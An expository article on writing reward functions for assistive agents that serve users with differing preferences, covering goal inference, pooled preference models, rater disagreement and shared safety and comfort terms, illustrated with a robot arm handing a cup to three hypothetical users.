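# Reward functions for assistive agents that serve many different users

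## What an assistive agent is rewarded for

An assistive agent is a system that helps a person achieve their own goals. Examples include a robot arm that feeds someone who cannot lift a fork, a copilot that steadies a drone while its pilot flies it, and a program that helps people write code. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a rule called the reward function gives the results a numerical score, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise that score.

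A reward function becomes difficult to write when the agent serves many people, because they want different things and nobody can tell the agent in advance what the next person will want. A designer can use the same reward function for every user (a user-agnostic reward) or fit its content or weights to one person (a user-specific reward). Many designs combine the two.

### One arm, one cup, three users

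A robot arm on a wheelchair might pass a cup of water to the person in the chair. User A wants the cup quickly. User B wants it to come slowly and stay well clear of their face. User C wants to steer the last 20 centimetres herself.

All three are hypothetical, but real people resemble them. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), participants with motor impairments found the speed of a feeding robot satisfactory on average, but one, Henry Evans, wanted it faster, and another felt threatened when the thick arm first approached her. C resembles the participants in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), who drive a robot to a cup, grip it and bring the straw to their mouths themselves. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted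 Feeding System*, built their feeding arm with two men with quadriplegia, one of whom explained the appeal: "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge". In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked ten people with mobility impairments to compare feeding robots that left more or fewer decisions to the user, and the group showed no clear preference for the more autonomous ones. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone wants the robot to do more.

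Reinforcement learning treats the handover as a Markov decision process (MDP), a series of steps in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the agent does in it. The state is the situation at one step, made up of the arm's joint angles, the cup's position and fullness, and the position of the user's head. An action is something the agent can do in one step, here a small turn of each joint. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues specified part of a policy when they gave their arm a slow setting, which turned the joints at 0.2 radians per second for most motions and 0.1 on the approach to the face.

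The reward function attaches a number to each step, and the agent learns a policy that makes the expected sum of those numbers as large as possible. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the only reward is 10 for delivering the cup, and γ is 0.99. A brisk delivery that takes 60 steps is worth 10 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 5.5, and a gentle one that takes 120 steps is worth about 3.0. The discount alone favors the brisk delivery, which suits A. To get B's gentle delivery, the designer has to add a term that lowers the value of the brisk one by more than about 2.5.

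*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) defines a reward for nearly this task. Its simulator contains six caregiving tasks, including one in which a robot helps a person drink from a cup of small particles that stand in for water. The robot is rewarded for moving the cup closer to the mouth, tilting it, and pouring water in. It is penalized for things people tend to dislike, each with a fixed weight, such as 1.0 for spilling on the person, 0.25 for speed, and 0.05 for forces above 10 newtons near the mouth. The simulator varies the person's body from trial to trial, adding a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion, but uses the same weights for everyone.

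Erickson and colleagues make the speed penalty proportional to speed, so although it looks like a concession to B, before discounting it gives the arm no reason to slow down on a given path. An arm that covers 80 centimetres at 40 centimetres per second is penalised for two seconds. At 10 centimetres per second the penalty is a quarter as large but lasts eight seconds, so the total is the same. The term does discourage detours. A penalty on the square of the speed would favour the slow approach B wants (0.08 against 0.32 for the fast one, with speed in metres per second), but A would then object.

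Neither version captures C's wish, which is about who moves the cup. The arm can pass through the same positions whether it moves alone or C steers it, so a reward computed only from positions would be the same in both cases. The reward must also take the user's own actions as input.

### A goal that only the user knows

If the user were known, assistance would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning on that user's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that agents rarely have such a reward, and leaves open whether a person has a single consistent one. The assistance problem is to help the user when the reward depends on something the user knows and the agent does not.

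The literature usually calls what is hidden from the agent a goal, and often means an object or a place, such as which of several cups the user wants. A, B and C all want the same cup, so for them the goal must also include how the cup is delivered. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the broader notion of hidden reward parameters.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the formal version that earlier work had established for shared autonomy, in which a person and an agent control one machine together. It takes the MDP above and changes four things:

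- The state becomes a pair (s, g), where s is the physical situation and g is the user's goal.
- The physical part changes from step to step as before, while g stays fixed.
- The agent observes s and the user's input, for example a push on a joystick, but never g.
- The reward depends on g, and so does the user's policy, written π_h(input | s, g), which gives the probability of each input under each goal.

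The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Because the person's input depends on their goal, each input is evidence about that goal. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three users' wishes, and the person pulls the joystick back when the cup is 30 centimetres away. If the probability of that input is 0.1 under A's wish, 0.8 under B's and 0.3 under C's, Bayes' rule gives the three wishes new probabilities of 0.08, 0.67 and 0.25. The agent then uses these to pick the action with the highest expected reward, including reward from later steps.

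That last calculation, choosing the best help, takes the most computation. Fern and Tadepalli studied this kind of problem in 2010, calling it a Hidden Goal MDP. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) reports their result that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete even when the assistant only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. No known method solves such problems efficiently in general, so practical systems approximate the best choice.

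A common shortcut is to plan as though the goal will become known right after the present step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) applies this shortcut to assistance games, in which a human and a robot maximize one reward that only the human fully knows. The reward depends on the human's action as well as the robot's, so it can represent a user like C. The paper argues that the shortcut is exact when both parties can independently arrive at the same unambiguous matching of goals to actions. In other cases it can lose reward, because an agent that plans this way never uses a step to learn the goal, such as by holding the cup still for a moment to see whether C reaches for the joystick.

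The formal version also assumes that the agent knows all the possible goals, the user's policy and the physics of the scene. Reddy and colleagues drop these assumptions in most of their experiments and let the user report success or failure, perhaps once per trial.

### Three meanings of "user-agnostic"

One reward for everybody can mean any of three constructions, and they fail in different places.

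A goal-agnostic reward does not depend on what the user wants to achieve. Penalties for collisions and spills are the simplest example, and Reddy and colleagues keep such terms in a general part of the reward, separate from the user's feedback. But a reward like this may not be enough to make the agent helpful. An arm that never moves never spills, so it scores perfectly on penalties alone even though the user gets no drink. Du and colleagues therefore add a reward for empowerment, a measure of how much the person's own actions can change what happens next. That might well lead the arm to bring the cup within C's reach, but it does not account for how fast B would like the cup to arrive.

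A goal-conditioned reward is a single formula that takes the user's goal as an input and rewards success at that goal. *NOPA* (2023), a method for household helpers, uses about the simplest version, which is the probability that the current state satisfies the user's goal minus a penalty for the helper's action. With the joystick numbers above, a delivery that satisfies only B's wish earns 0.67 minus the penalty, and one that satisfies only A's earns 0.08 minus the penalty. The formula is the same for every user, so all the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities.

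*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) shows how much can depend on the estimate of the goal. Its copilot receives a penalty of 10 for a collision, a reward for progress toward the goal it currently rates most likely, and a penalty for assisting more than it needs to. When the experimenters removed the terms one at a time, performance suffered most without the progress term, which also rewards the copilot for moving toward the wrong place when the estimate is wrong.

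In simulation, designers can specify each user's preferences directly. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated caregiving tasks, gives the agent the simulated person's preferred ranges of force and speed, a penalty for repeated contact, and a weight for each. These preferences account for 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum reward per step. Replacing one person's numbers with another's changes which behaviour is rewarded most, but not the reward formula. With a real person, the agent would not have these numbers. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) also uses simulated users with different weights, but it assumes by default that the robot's reward and the human's do not match, which is closer to what a deployed robot arm would face.

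Du and colleagues tested what happens when an assistive agent's list of candidate goals omits the true one. In their grid world, four heavy blocks hem in a simulated person, and an agent that is not told where the person is heading can move the blocks. The person reached the goal in every trial when the agent's list of two candidates included it, but in only 55 per cent of trials when it was missing, because the agent sometimes put a block on top of it. An agent that used empowerment instead of a list succeeded every time, though successful trips took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.57. The simulated person was very simple, so the 55 per cent should not be read as a forecast for real homes, but an arm whose list omits what C wants could get in her way for the same reason.

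The remaining construction is a pooled reward model, one function fitted to the judgements of many people. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use the phrase "user-agnostic reward modeling" for exactly this. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward that accounts for the choices. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

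P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If a fast delivery is worth 3 to A and a slow one is worth 1, the difference is 2, and A picks the fast delivery with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. In the other 12% or so of comparisons, A picks the slow one out of inattention or whim. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this model for a robot arm that hands people a marker, a cup or a spoon. It adds a rationality parameter β that multiplies the reward. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, they choose the better option more often.

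If B has the opposite values, 1 for fast and 3 for slow, and we pool equal numbers of choices from A and B, fast wins half the time and the best single fit scores both deliveries the same. Lee and colleagues give the example of one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones, where the averaged reward satisfies neither. Uneven numbers are arguably worse. If people like A supply 70 per cent of the comparisons, fast wins about 65 per cent of them and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to about 0.63. With nothing else in the reward, that difference is still enough to make an agent that maximizes it deliver fast every time, even to B.

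Developers still pool data across users because data from any one person is scarce. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, contribute an average of 5.7 conversations each. Physical limits make data from disabled users scarce. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to compare pairs of robot settings. A complete set required 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit.

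Shankar and colleagues also object that real preferences can be circular, which no Bradley–Terry reward can represent. If a user prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Their example, which is not strictly circular, is a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. A reward that scores the combination can represent these preferences, but an additive reward, which sums separate scores for speed and silence, cannot. Dennler and colleagues, like many others, assume an additive reward.

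The design work follows a rough order. The designer first checks whether one reward could serve all the intended users, then writes the terms they share and decides how much to reward the user's control over events. Next, the designer works out how to learn what the current user wants, and sets a rule for cases where users want incompatible things or where a user's wishes conflict with those of bystanders, people the agent affects but doesn't serve. Finally, the designer tests the reward on held-out users, whose data was not used to design or train it.

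## Checking whether one reward can serve all users

Before writing any reward terms, the designer can check whether the best action in a given situation depends on the user. If it doesn't, a single reward can work, even if users value things differently. For example, if user A would give up a lot to avoid a spill and user B only a little, an assistive arm should still keep the cup level for both, and one reward can train it to do so. A single reward fails when two users in the same situation need different actions and the reward has no input that distinguishes them.

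### The cost of one behaviour for everyone

Dennler and colleagues describe a conflict much like the one between A and B, in which one person wants a robot to hand over an item as fast as possible and another wants it to stay far away from a family heirloom. To measure such a conflict, suppose A, B and C each score four ways of delivering the cup on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | User A | User B | User C | Average |
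|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Slow and clear of the face | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5.00 |
| Hand over control | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5.67 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

Handing over control has the best average, 5.67 points. An agent that knew its user would deliver fast to A, deliver slowly to B and let C steer, earning 10 points each time. Using a single reward therefore loses 4.33 points per delivery on average. The loss falls entirely on A, who gets 3 points instead of 10, and B, who gets 4.

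If u_i(b) is the score that user i gives to behaviour b, the cost is

average over i of [max over b of u_i(b)] − max over b of [average over i of u_i(b)]

This is never negative. It is zero only if some behaviour is best, or tied for best, for every user.

A more elaborate reward doesn't help as long as it ignores who the user is. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so averaging its value over users gives the same number as computing its value under the users' average reward. The single policy that does best on average is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this in 2007 for an agent that is unsure which reward is the true one, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) generalizes their result. A proof in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the case where using a single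 policy loses no reward, which requires the policy to be optimal for every reward that might be true.

The answer also depends on the mix of users. If 60 per cent of users resembled A and 20 per cent each resembled B and C, fast delivery would average 6.2 and overtake handing over control, at 4.6. The loss from using a single reward would fall to 3.8.

The result also depends on the scale of each person's scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can only reveal differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of A's scores would change neither A's choices nor the figure of 4.33, but tripling them would make fast delivery the best single behaviour. Comparisons are a weak guide to the right scale because, in a Bradley–Terry model, caring more and answering more consistently lead to the same choices.

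Finally, the designer may have left a behaviour out of the table. Suppose the arm could ask the user which delivery they want, and being asked lowers every user's score by 1 point. That behaviour scores 9 with all three users, and the cost drops to 1. However, a reward that trains the arm to follow the answer must take the answer as an input, which makes it a goal-conditioned reward. Evidence from the user's actions helps in the same way. The joystick movement in the earlier example made B's wish the most likely, and after it the slow delivery has an expected score of about 7.6.

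### Why a reward without goals can be empty

A designer could try to avoid the conflict by leaving goals out of the reward and rewarding states that are good whatever the user wants. The most direct way of doing this gives every state the same reward.

Suppose there are n states and the user's goal is one of them. The reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 in every other. The agent knows nothing about the user, so it gives each state a probability of 1/n of being the goal. The expected reward in any state is then

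(1/n) × 1 + ((n − 1)/n) × 0 = 1/n

Every policy earns 1/n at each step, for a discounted total of 1/(n(1 − γ)). With n = 1,000 states and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total is 0.1 whether the arm delivers the cup, drops it or never moves. Training on this reward therefore cannot favor one policy over another.

The derivation assumes that the agent receives a reward at every step it spends in the goal state. If it receives the reward only on the first visit, visiting new states is better than staying put, so the best policy is to search. An arm with this reward would carry the cup past every place where someone might want it.

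Unequal probabilities would also break the tie, but only by adding assumptions about users' goals. The expected reward of a state is then the probability that it is the goal. If 40 per cent of users want the cup at their mouth and no other place is as popular, the arm maximises expected reward by taking it to the mouth every time. This reward is user-agnostic, but it depends on a guess about which goal is most common.

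Even when all goals are equally likely, the user can still reach more of them from some states than from others. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) makes the same assumptions, a uniform distribution over goal states and a reward of 1 at the goal, but it supposes that someone will later learn the goal and take the shortest route to it. A goal N steps away is then worth γᴺ.

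Suppose a cup can stand at any of five places in a row on a table or lie broken on the floor. Moving it one place or knocking it off the table takes one step, and a broken cup stays broken. With γ = 0.9, the average over the six goals is about 0.89 when the cup is in the middle of the row, 0.83 when it is at either end, and 0.17 when it is on the floor. The flat reward would give all six states 0.17.

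The difference arises because the flat reward averages over goals before anyone chooses what to do, while Krakovna and colleagues find the best route to each goal and then average. The figure of 10 for the cup likewise averages over users who each get what they want. Krakovna and colleagues' method rewards an agent for keeping goals within reach, but in its basic form it also gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person about to eat it.

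### What a pooled reward model learns

The designer needs to know every user's scores to make the cup table. Developers more often have comparisons from many people and fit one Bradley–Terry reward to all the comparisons.

Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer behaviour X to behaviour Y by 2, and the other 40 per cent prefer Y by 2. As before, a difference of 2 means picking the favourite 88 per cent of the time. If everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, X wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.576 of them. The fitted difference is the one that would produce this share in a single user:

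ln(0.576 / 0.424) ≈ 0.31

The agent gives everyone X. Average utility favours X by 0.4, so the fit gets the order right.

If the 40 per cent instead prefer Y by 8, they choose X only about three times in 10,000. They rarely chose X before, so its share of wins falls only to 0.529 and the fitted difference to about 0.11. The agent still gives everyone X, although X's average utility relative to Y is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −2. The agent would choose X however strongly the minority preferred Y, because X's share of wins would be 0.528 even if they never chose it.

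*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the general form. Let L be the difference in utility between two options for one user, let β scale that difference, and let σ be the Bradley–Terry curve that converts it into a probability. One comparison from each of many users shows whether the average of σ(βL) is above one half. The designer wants to know whether the average of L is above zero, and the two answers can differ because σ is curved.

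*Differential Voting* (2026) notes that for one fixed pair of options, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers whichever wins most comparisons, which need not be the one most people prefer. If the 60 per cent who prefer X gave it a reward only 1 higher than Y's, they would choose it 73 per cent of the time. If the other 40 per cent almost always chose Y, X would win about 44 per cent of all comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical" user, and measure how badly real users can fare under it. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, for the worst possible population. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

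(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some population the method achieves at most about 40 per cent of what was possible. Ordinary populations may do much better than this worst case, but collecting single comparisons from more people can't guarantee a good average.

With three or more options, the pooled fit can also favour one that nobody much likes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that, even with unlimited data, the fit ranks options by a version of the Borda rule, a voting rule that here scores each option by how often it wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and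 long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium ranks first because it wins about 50.3 per cent of its comparisons against each of the others.

The same thing happens with the cup. If A, B and C compare every pair of behaviours equally often, with β = 1, the compromise wins about 60 per cent of its comparisons and handing over control wins 57 per cent. An agent maximising the pooled reward would therefore choose the compromise, which is no one's favourite and averages 5 when another behaviour averages 5.67.

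The pooled ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one option's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, although no user's preferences change. They also find a reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The answer ranked first in the pooled data was the second or third preference of each political group. They chose the question as an illustration and estimated the groups' rewards with a model, so the example is weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

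Developers can recover the average utility if they collect more than one anonymous answer per person. Aiyer and Shao study asking the same user the same question several times. The number of repeats needed depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. This number grows at least as fast as 1/Δ² for the simplest method, but with log(1/Δ) for their better methods, so halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. Their analysis treats the repeats as independent, which is doubtful when people remember the answer they just gave. Repeats are also scarce: in its January 2024 data, LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

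*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses the time a person takes to choose as further evidence of how much they care. It assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. Another problem for assistive robots is that a user with a tremor or a weak grip may answer slowly for reasons unrelated to the choice.

### How much people disagree

None of this matters much if users mostly want the same thing. The best recent measurements of whether they do come from people judging language models' answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of the pairs.

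Jha compared the experts with the crowd on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. In a smaller set of 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the test's own authors and outside experts named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent. Over all the pairs, the MultiPref figure ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on how one treats a split within a group.

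Despite this, the experts and the crowd ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically. Jha attributes that partly to luck and to the small number of models, and estimates that a ranking of twenty would almost certainly have differed between the groups. Their disagreements are more likely to affect a reward model, since it learns from individual verdicts, though Jha tested this only for language models acting as judges. All three he tested agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a developer who replaces human raters with such a judge is still choosing whose preferences to follow.

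Some disagreement between users is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between pairs of answers and later judged some of the pairs again. They chose the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Two people with the same preferences who were this inconsistent would also agree only about 68 per cent of the time. So users who disagree on a third of comparisons may still have the same preferences.

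We can't simply subtract that third from Jha's 50.1 per cent, because the tasks and raters were different, and 75 comparisons leave a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Discarding careless raters is also unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated related items in a dataset called PluriHarms. Most raters were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, so there was no separate cluster of careless raters to remove.

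To tell real differences from noise, a designer needs several people to answer the same question and at least some of them to answer it twice. Many datasets can't be used for this. Jha could not use PRISM because only one person rated each conversation, or HelpSteer2 because it does not record who gave each rating. It is also unclear how far these figures apply to assistive robots, since people may well disagree more about an arm approaching their face than about a paragraph of text.

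### When pooling is the better choice

When users agree, fitting a separate reward to each of them wastes data. Suppose everyone prefers X to Y by 1, so that each person picks X 73 per cent of the time. If the agent follows the majority of five comparisons from each user, it will choose wrongly for about one user in eight. If it pools the comparisons of 100 such users, it will almost never choose wrongly.

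Pooling everyone's data can be more accurate than learning each user's preference separately, even when some users disagree. If 10 per cent of users prefer Y by 1, the pooled choice is wrong for them, but relying on five comparisons per person would be wrong for about 12 per cent of users. When people prefer one option by 2, five comparisons give the wrong answer for only 1.4 per cent of them, so even a small minority is worth identifying. Some methods, like the one Lee and colleagues propose, avoid choosing between the two approaches by learning shared patterns from everyone and weights for each user.

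In one small experiment, separating users improved predictions very little. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, trained reward models on the judgements of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled model predicted the preferred summary 52.1 per cent of the time. When they split the raters into two groups with a model for each, the figures were 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. They report no margins of error, and all three scores are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the models had learned too little for the comparison to show much about whether separating users helps.

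Sometimes a single policy is also the right choice even though users' tastes differ. Shirali and colleagues mention questions of truth and safety, where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than what an individual would like to hear. They add that a single policy is unavoidable when the agent cannot observe what type of user it is serving.

The designer can check one part of the reward at a time. A, B and C disagree about speed and who steers, but presumably all of them want the water to stay in the cup. If the arm can avoid spills without giving up anything else, the best action is the same for everyone, and a shared penalty for spilling makes no user worse off. If going fast always spills a few drops, A may accept a spill that B would not, so the weight on spilling also depends on the user.

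## Writing the terms that every user shares

Designers usually start with the terms that an agent can compute without knowing anything about its user. These cover safety (collisions and spills), effort (fuel or energy), comfort (force on the skin, speed near the face), restraint (how far the agent departs from what the user is doing) and keeping options open (not breaking a cup that somebody may want later). Each term still needs a weight.

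### Splitting the reward in two

Reddy and colleagues write the copilot's reward as a sum:

R(s, a, s′) = R_general(s, a, s′) + R_feedback(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The designer writes R_general beforehand, and the copilot can compute it at every step. The copilot has no formula for R_feedback and receives it from the user, for example when the user presses a button at the end of a trial.

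The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. R_general penalised speed and tilt, since moving fast and tipping over are dangerous wherever the player means to land. R_feedback gave a large reward for landing at the site and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. The copilot could not see the flags, so it had to infer the landing site from the player's key presses.

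Splitting the reward also saves the user's time. A copilot may need hundreds of trials to learn to fly, and R_general can score every step without a user present. Reddy and colleagues therefore pretrained the copilot in simulation without a pilot, then fine-tuned it on data from the person it would help.

The copilot takes the action closest to the player's among those that are good enough. If it always took the action it rated best, players would lose control of the craft, and their input would get worse because they could no longer see what their key presses did. To score each action, the copilot estimates its value (the expected sum of future rewards) and subtracts the value of the worst action. An action is good enough if its score is at least (1 − α) times the best action's score, where α is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose the player steers left with the main engine off, which scores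 3, and the best action is steering left with the engine on, which scores 10. With α = 0.6, the cut-off is 4, so the copilot keeps the player's steering and turns the engine on. With α = 0.8, the cut-off is 2, so the player's action goes through unchanged.

Twelve people played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, with α at 0.6. All twelve landed at the site more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Together, player and copilot also landed correctly more often than the copilot did alone, though they crashed more often than it did. Players generally found the copilot useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent. The slowness may come from R_general, since a speed penalty that protects a pilot who is about to crash also slows pilots who aren't in danger.

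Experiments with simulated pilots suggest that a copilot's general flying skill helps some pilots much more than others. Flying alone, a pilot with slow reactions landed correctly in 15 per cent of trials. A copilot trained without a pilot raised that to 29 per cent, close to the 31 per cent achieved with a copilot trained alongside that pilot. Another pilot only nudged the craft sideways toward the landing site and left the rest to the copilot. It landed correctly in 2 per cent of trials with the copilot trained without a pilot, against 46 per cent with one trained alongside it. The slow pilot mostly needed a steadier craft, while the second needed a copilot that could interpret its nudges, which a copilot can't learn without a pilot.

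Four people then flew a real quadrotor drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, and the copilot was not told which. The tolerance was 1 while a pilot was pressing a key and 0 otherwise, so the copilot flew only when the pilot let go. The pilots consistently reached the pad with the copilot's help and rarely without it, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

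In this experiment, R_general penalised distance from the pad, on the reasoning that moving toward it helps every pilot. This was true because the experimenters had told every pilot to land there. Anyone who wanted to land on the floor beside the pad would have had to correct for the copilot each time they released the keys. R_general therefore already contained half of the goal, and users could decide only the camera angle.

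### Correcting the user as little as possible

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, dropped the user's feedback and trained a copilot on general terms alone. The user chooses an action a_h, the copilot adds a correction a_r, and the machine carries out a_h + a_r. The copilot learns its policy by solving

minimise E[‖a_r‖] subject to J ≥ d

where ‖a_r‖ is the size of the correction, J is the expected discounted sum of R_general, and d is a threshold that the designer sets. Without the first half, the copilot could avoid collisions by cancelling every command, as Schaff and Walter point out. Penalising the correction leaves the user in charge of where to go.

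During training, the copilot minimises E[‖a_r‖] + λ(d − J), and the training procedure raises λ while J is below d. The designer sets the required level of safety, d, and training finds the weight λ that achieves it, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many units of correction a crash is worth.

R_general penalised crashing and leaving the area, and it encouraged slow, level flight. In the lunar tasks, it also included a small penalty for using fuel. Schaff and Walter trained each copilot with neural networks that imitated real novices, nine for the spacecraft and fourteen for a simulated drone. They never adjusted a copilot to an individual user.

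In the first study, 16 people played Lunar Lander and a variant in which they had to fly to a floating target. The target was sometimes in a top corner of the screen where the copilot had not been trained to go. The same copilot served both tasks, and every participant succeeded significantly more often with it. The average success rate with the copilot in Lunar Lander was 90 per cent. Schaff and Walter put the rate for Reddy and colleagues' players at between 30 and 80 per cent, but the two versions of the game differed in their controls and in how easily the craft broke, so the rates are only loosely comparable. Participants even rated the copilot as more consistent than a placebo that never changed their commands.

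The drone study, also with 16 people, went less well. Eleven crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. A common observation was that the copilot overrode commands to keep the drone stable, so more flights ran out of time.

The trade-off between avoiding crashes and reaching the target could be much worse in simulation. A slow-reacting pilot flying alone reached the target in 68 per cent of flights and crashed in 23 per cent. With a copilot trained on the same kind of pilot, crashes fell to under 1 per cent, but successes fell to 6 per cent.

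The difference between the tasks probably comes from R_general itself. A spacecraft that stays slow and upright has done most of what a good landing requires. A quadrotor has to tilt to travel sideways, so a term that encourages level flight makes it harder to reach any target that isn't directly above or below. The penalty on corrections was meant to prevent this, but it measures thrust and torque, not what the user fails to get done. A modest correction at every step may still stop a drone from reaching its target.

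### Progress needs a destination

BRACE, the copilot in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, mixes the user's command with an expert controller's. The machine carries out (1 − m) times the user's command plus m times the controller's, where m is the controller's share, between 0 and 1. BRACE's reward has six terms, in which p is the probability the copilot currently assigns to the most likely goal.

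| What the term counts | Weight | What the agent or designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Each collision | −10 | Where the obstacles are |
| Distance gained toward the goal, times p | +3 | The likely goal |
| m times p, when near the likely goal | +2.5 | The likely goal |
| m, when far from every target | −1.5 | The list of possible targets |
| m², everywhere | −1.5 | Nothing about the user |
| Logarithm of the probability given to the true goal | +2 | The true goal |

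The BRACE paper calls this design "domain-agnostic" and says that moving it to another task mainly means resetting two weights, one for safety and one for how readily the copilot steps in. That may well be true of tasks, but it doesn't make the reward independent of the user, because only the collision term and the m² term work without a list of goals.

In practice, even the collision weight's effect depends on the goal estimate, because the weight matters only relative to the reward for progress. A collision cancels the reward from 3.3 units of progress when the copilot is certain of the goal, and from 8.3 units when p is 0.4. A fixed penalty therefore makes the copilot more cautious when it is unsure where the user is going. That seems sensible, but it is a side effect that nobody chose when setting the safety weight.

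In training with simulated users, removing the progress term lowered cumulative reward the most. Training without the collision term started badly and later recovered, while training without the m² term produced a copilot that helped too much and ended with a lower score. If each version was scored only on the terms it was trained with, some of the drop from removing a positive term reflects the missing term rather than worse behaviour. In a separate test, the experimenters replaced the copilot's goal probabilities with equal ones, and the success rate fell by 7.4 per cent while trials took 27 per cent longer. The two tests are fairly good evidence that much of BRACE's value comes from its estimate of where the user wants to go.

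If BRACE had only the collision and m² terms, its best policy would be to leave the user alone until a collision was imminent. Schaff and Walter's copilot does roughly that by design. Whether this is enough depends on why users fail. Novices in Lunar Lander fail mainly by crashing, which general terms can prevent. But a person who can't hold a steady line toward a cup needs help reaching it, and a reward for reaching it has to include a destination.

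The right weight on m² also depends on the user's taste. Twelve people used BRACE to move a cursor past obstacles to a target, and their success rate rose from 72 per cent unaided to 98 per cent. A few of them still said they preferred to work without assistance. User C would probably agree with them and want a higher penalty on m than A would.

### Comfort terms and their weights

Erickson and colleagues' simulator adds a comfort reward to the reward for completing the task. The comfort reward consists of seven penalties, each of which can be turned on or off for a given task. Three are the penalties on speed, spilling and high force described earlier. A fourth, for food or water entering the mouth too fast, has a weight of 1.0. The other three each have a weight of 0.01 and cover force applied away from the intended spot, force from clothing on the body, and high pressure from a large tool.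 Erickson and colleagues offer the weights as a baseline that works across tasks and do not present them as measurements of anyone's comfort.

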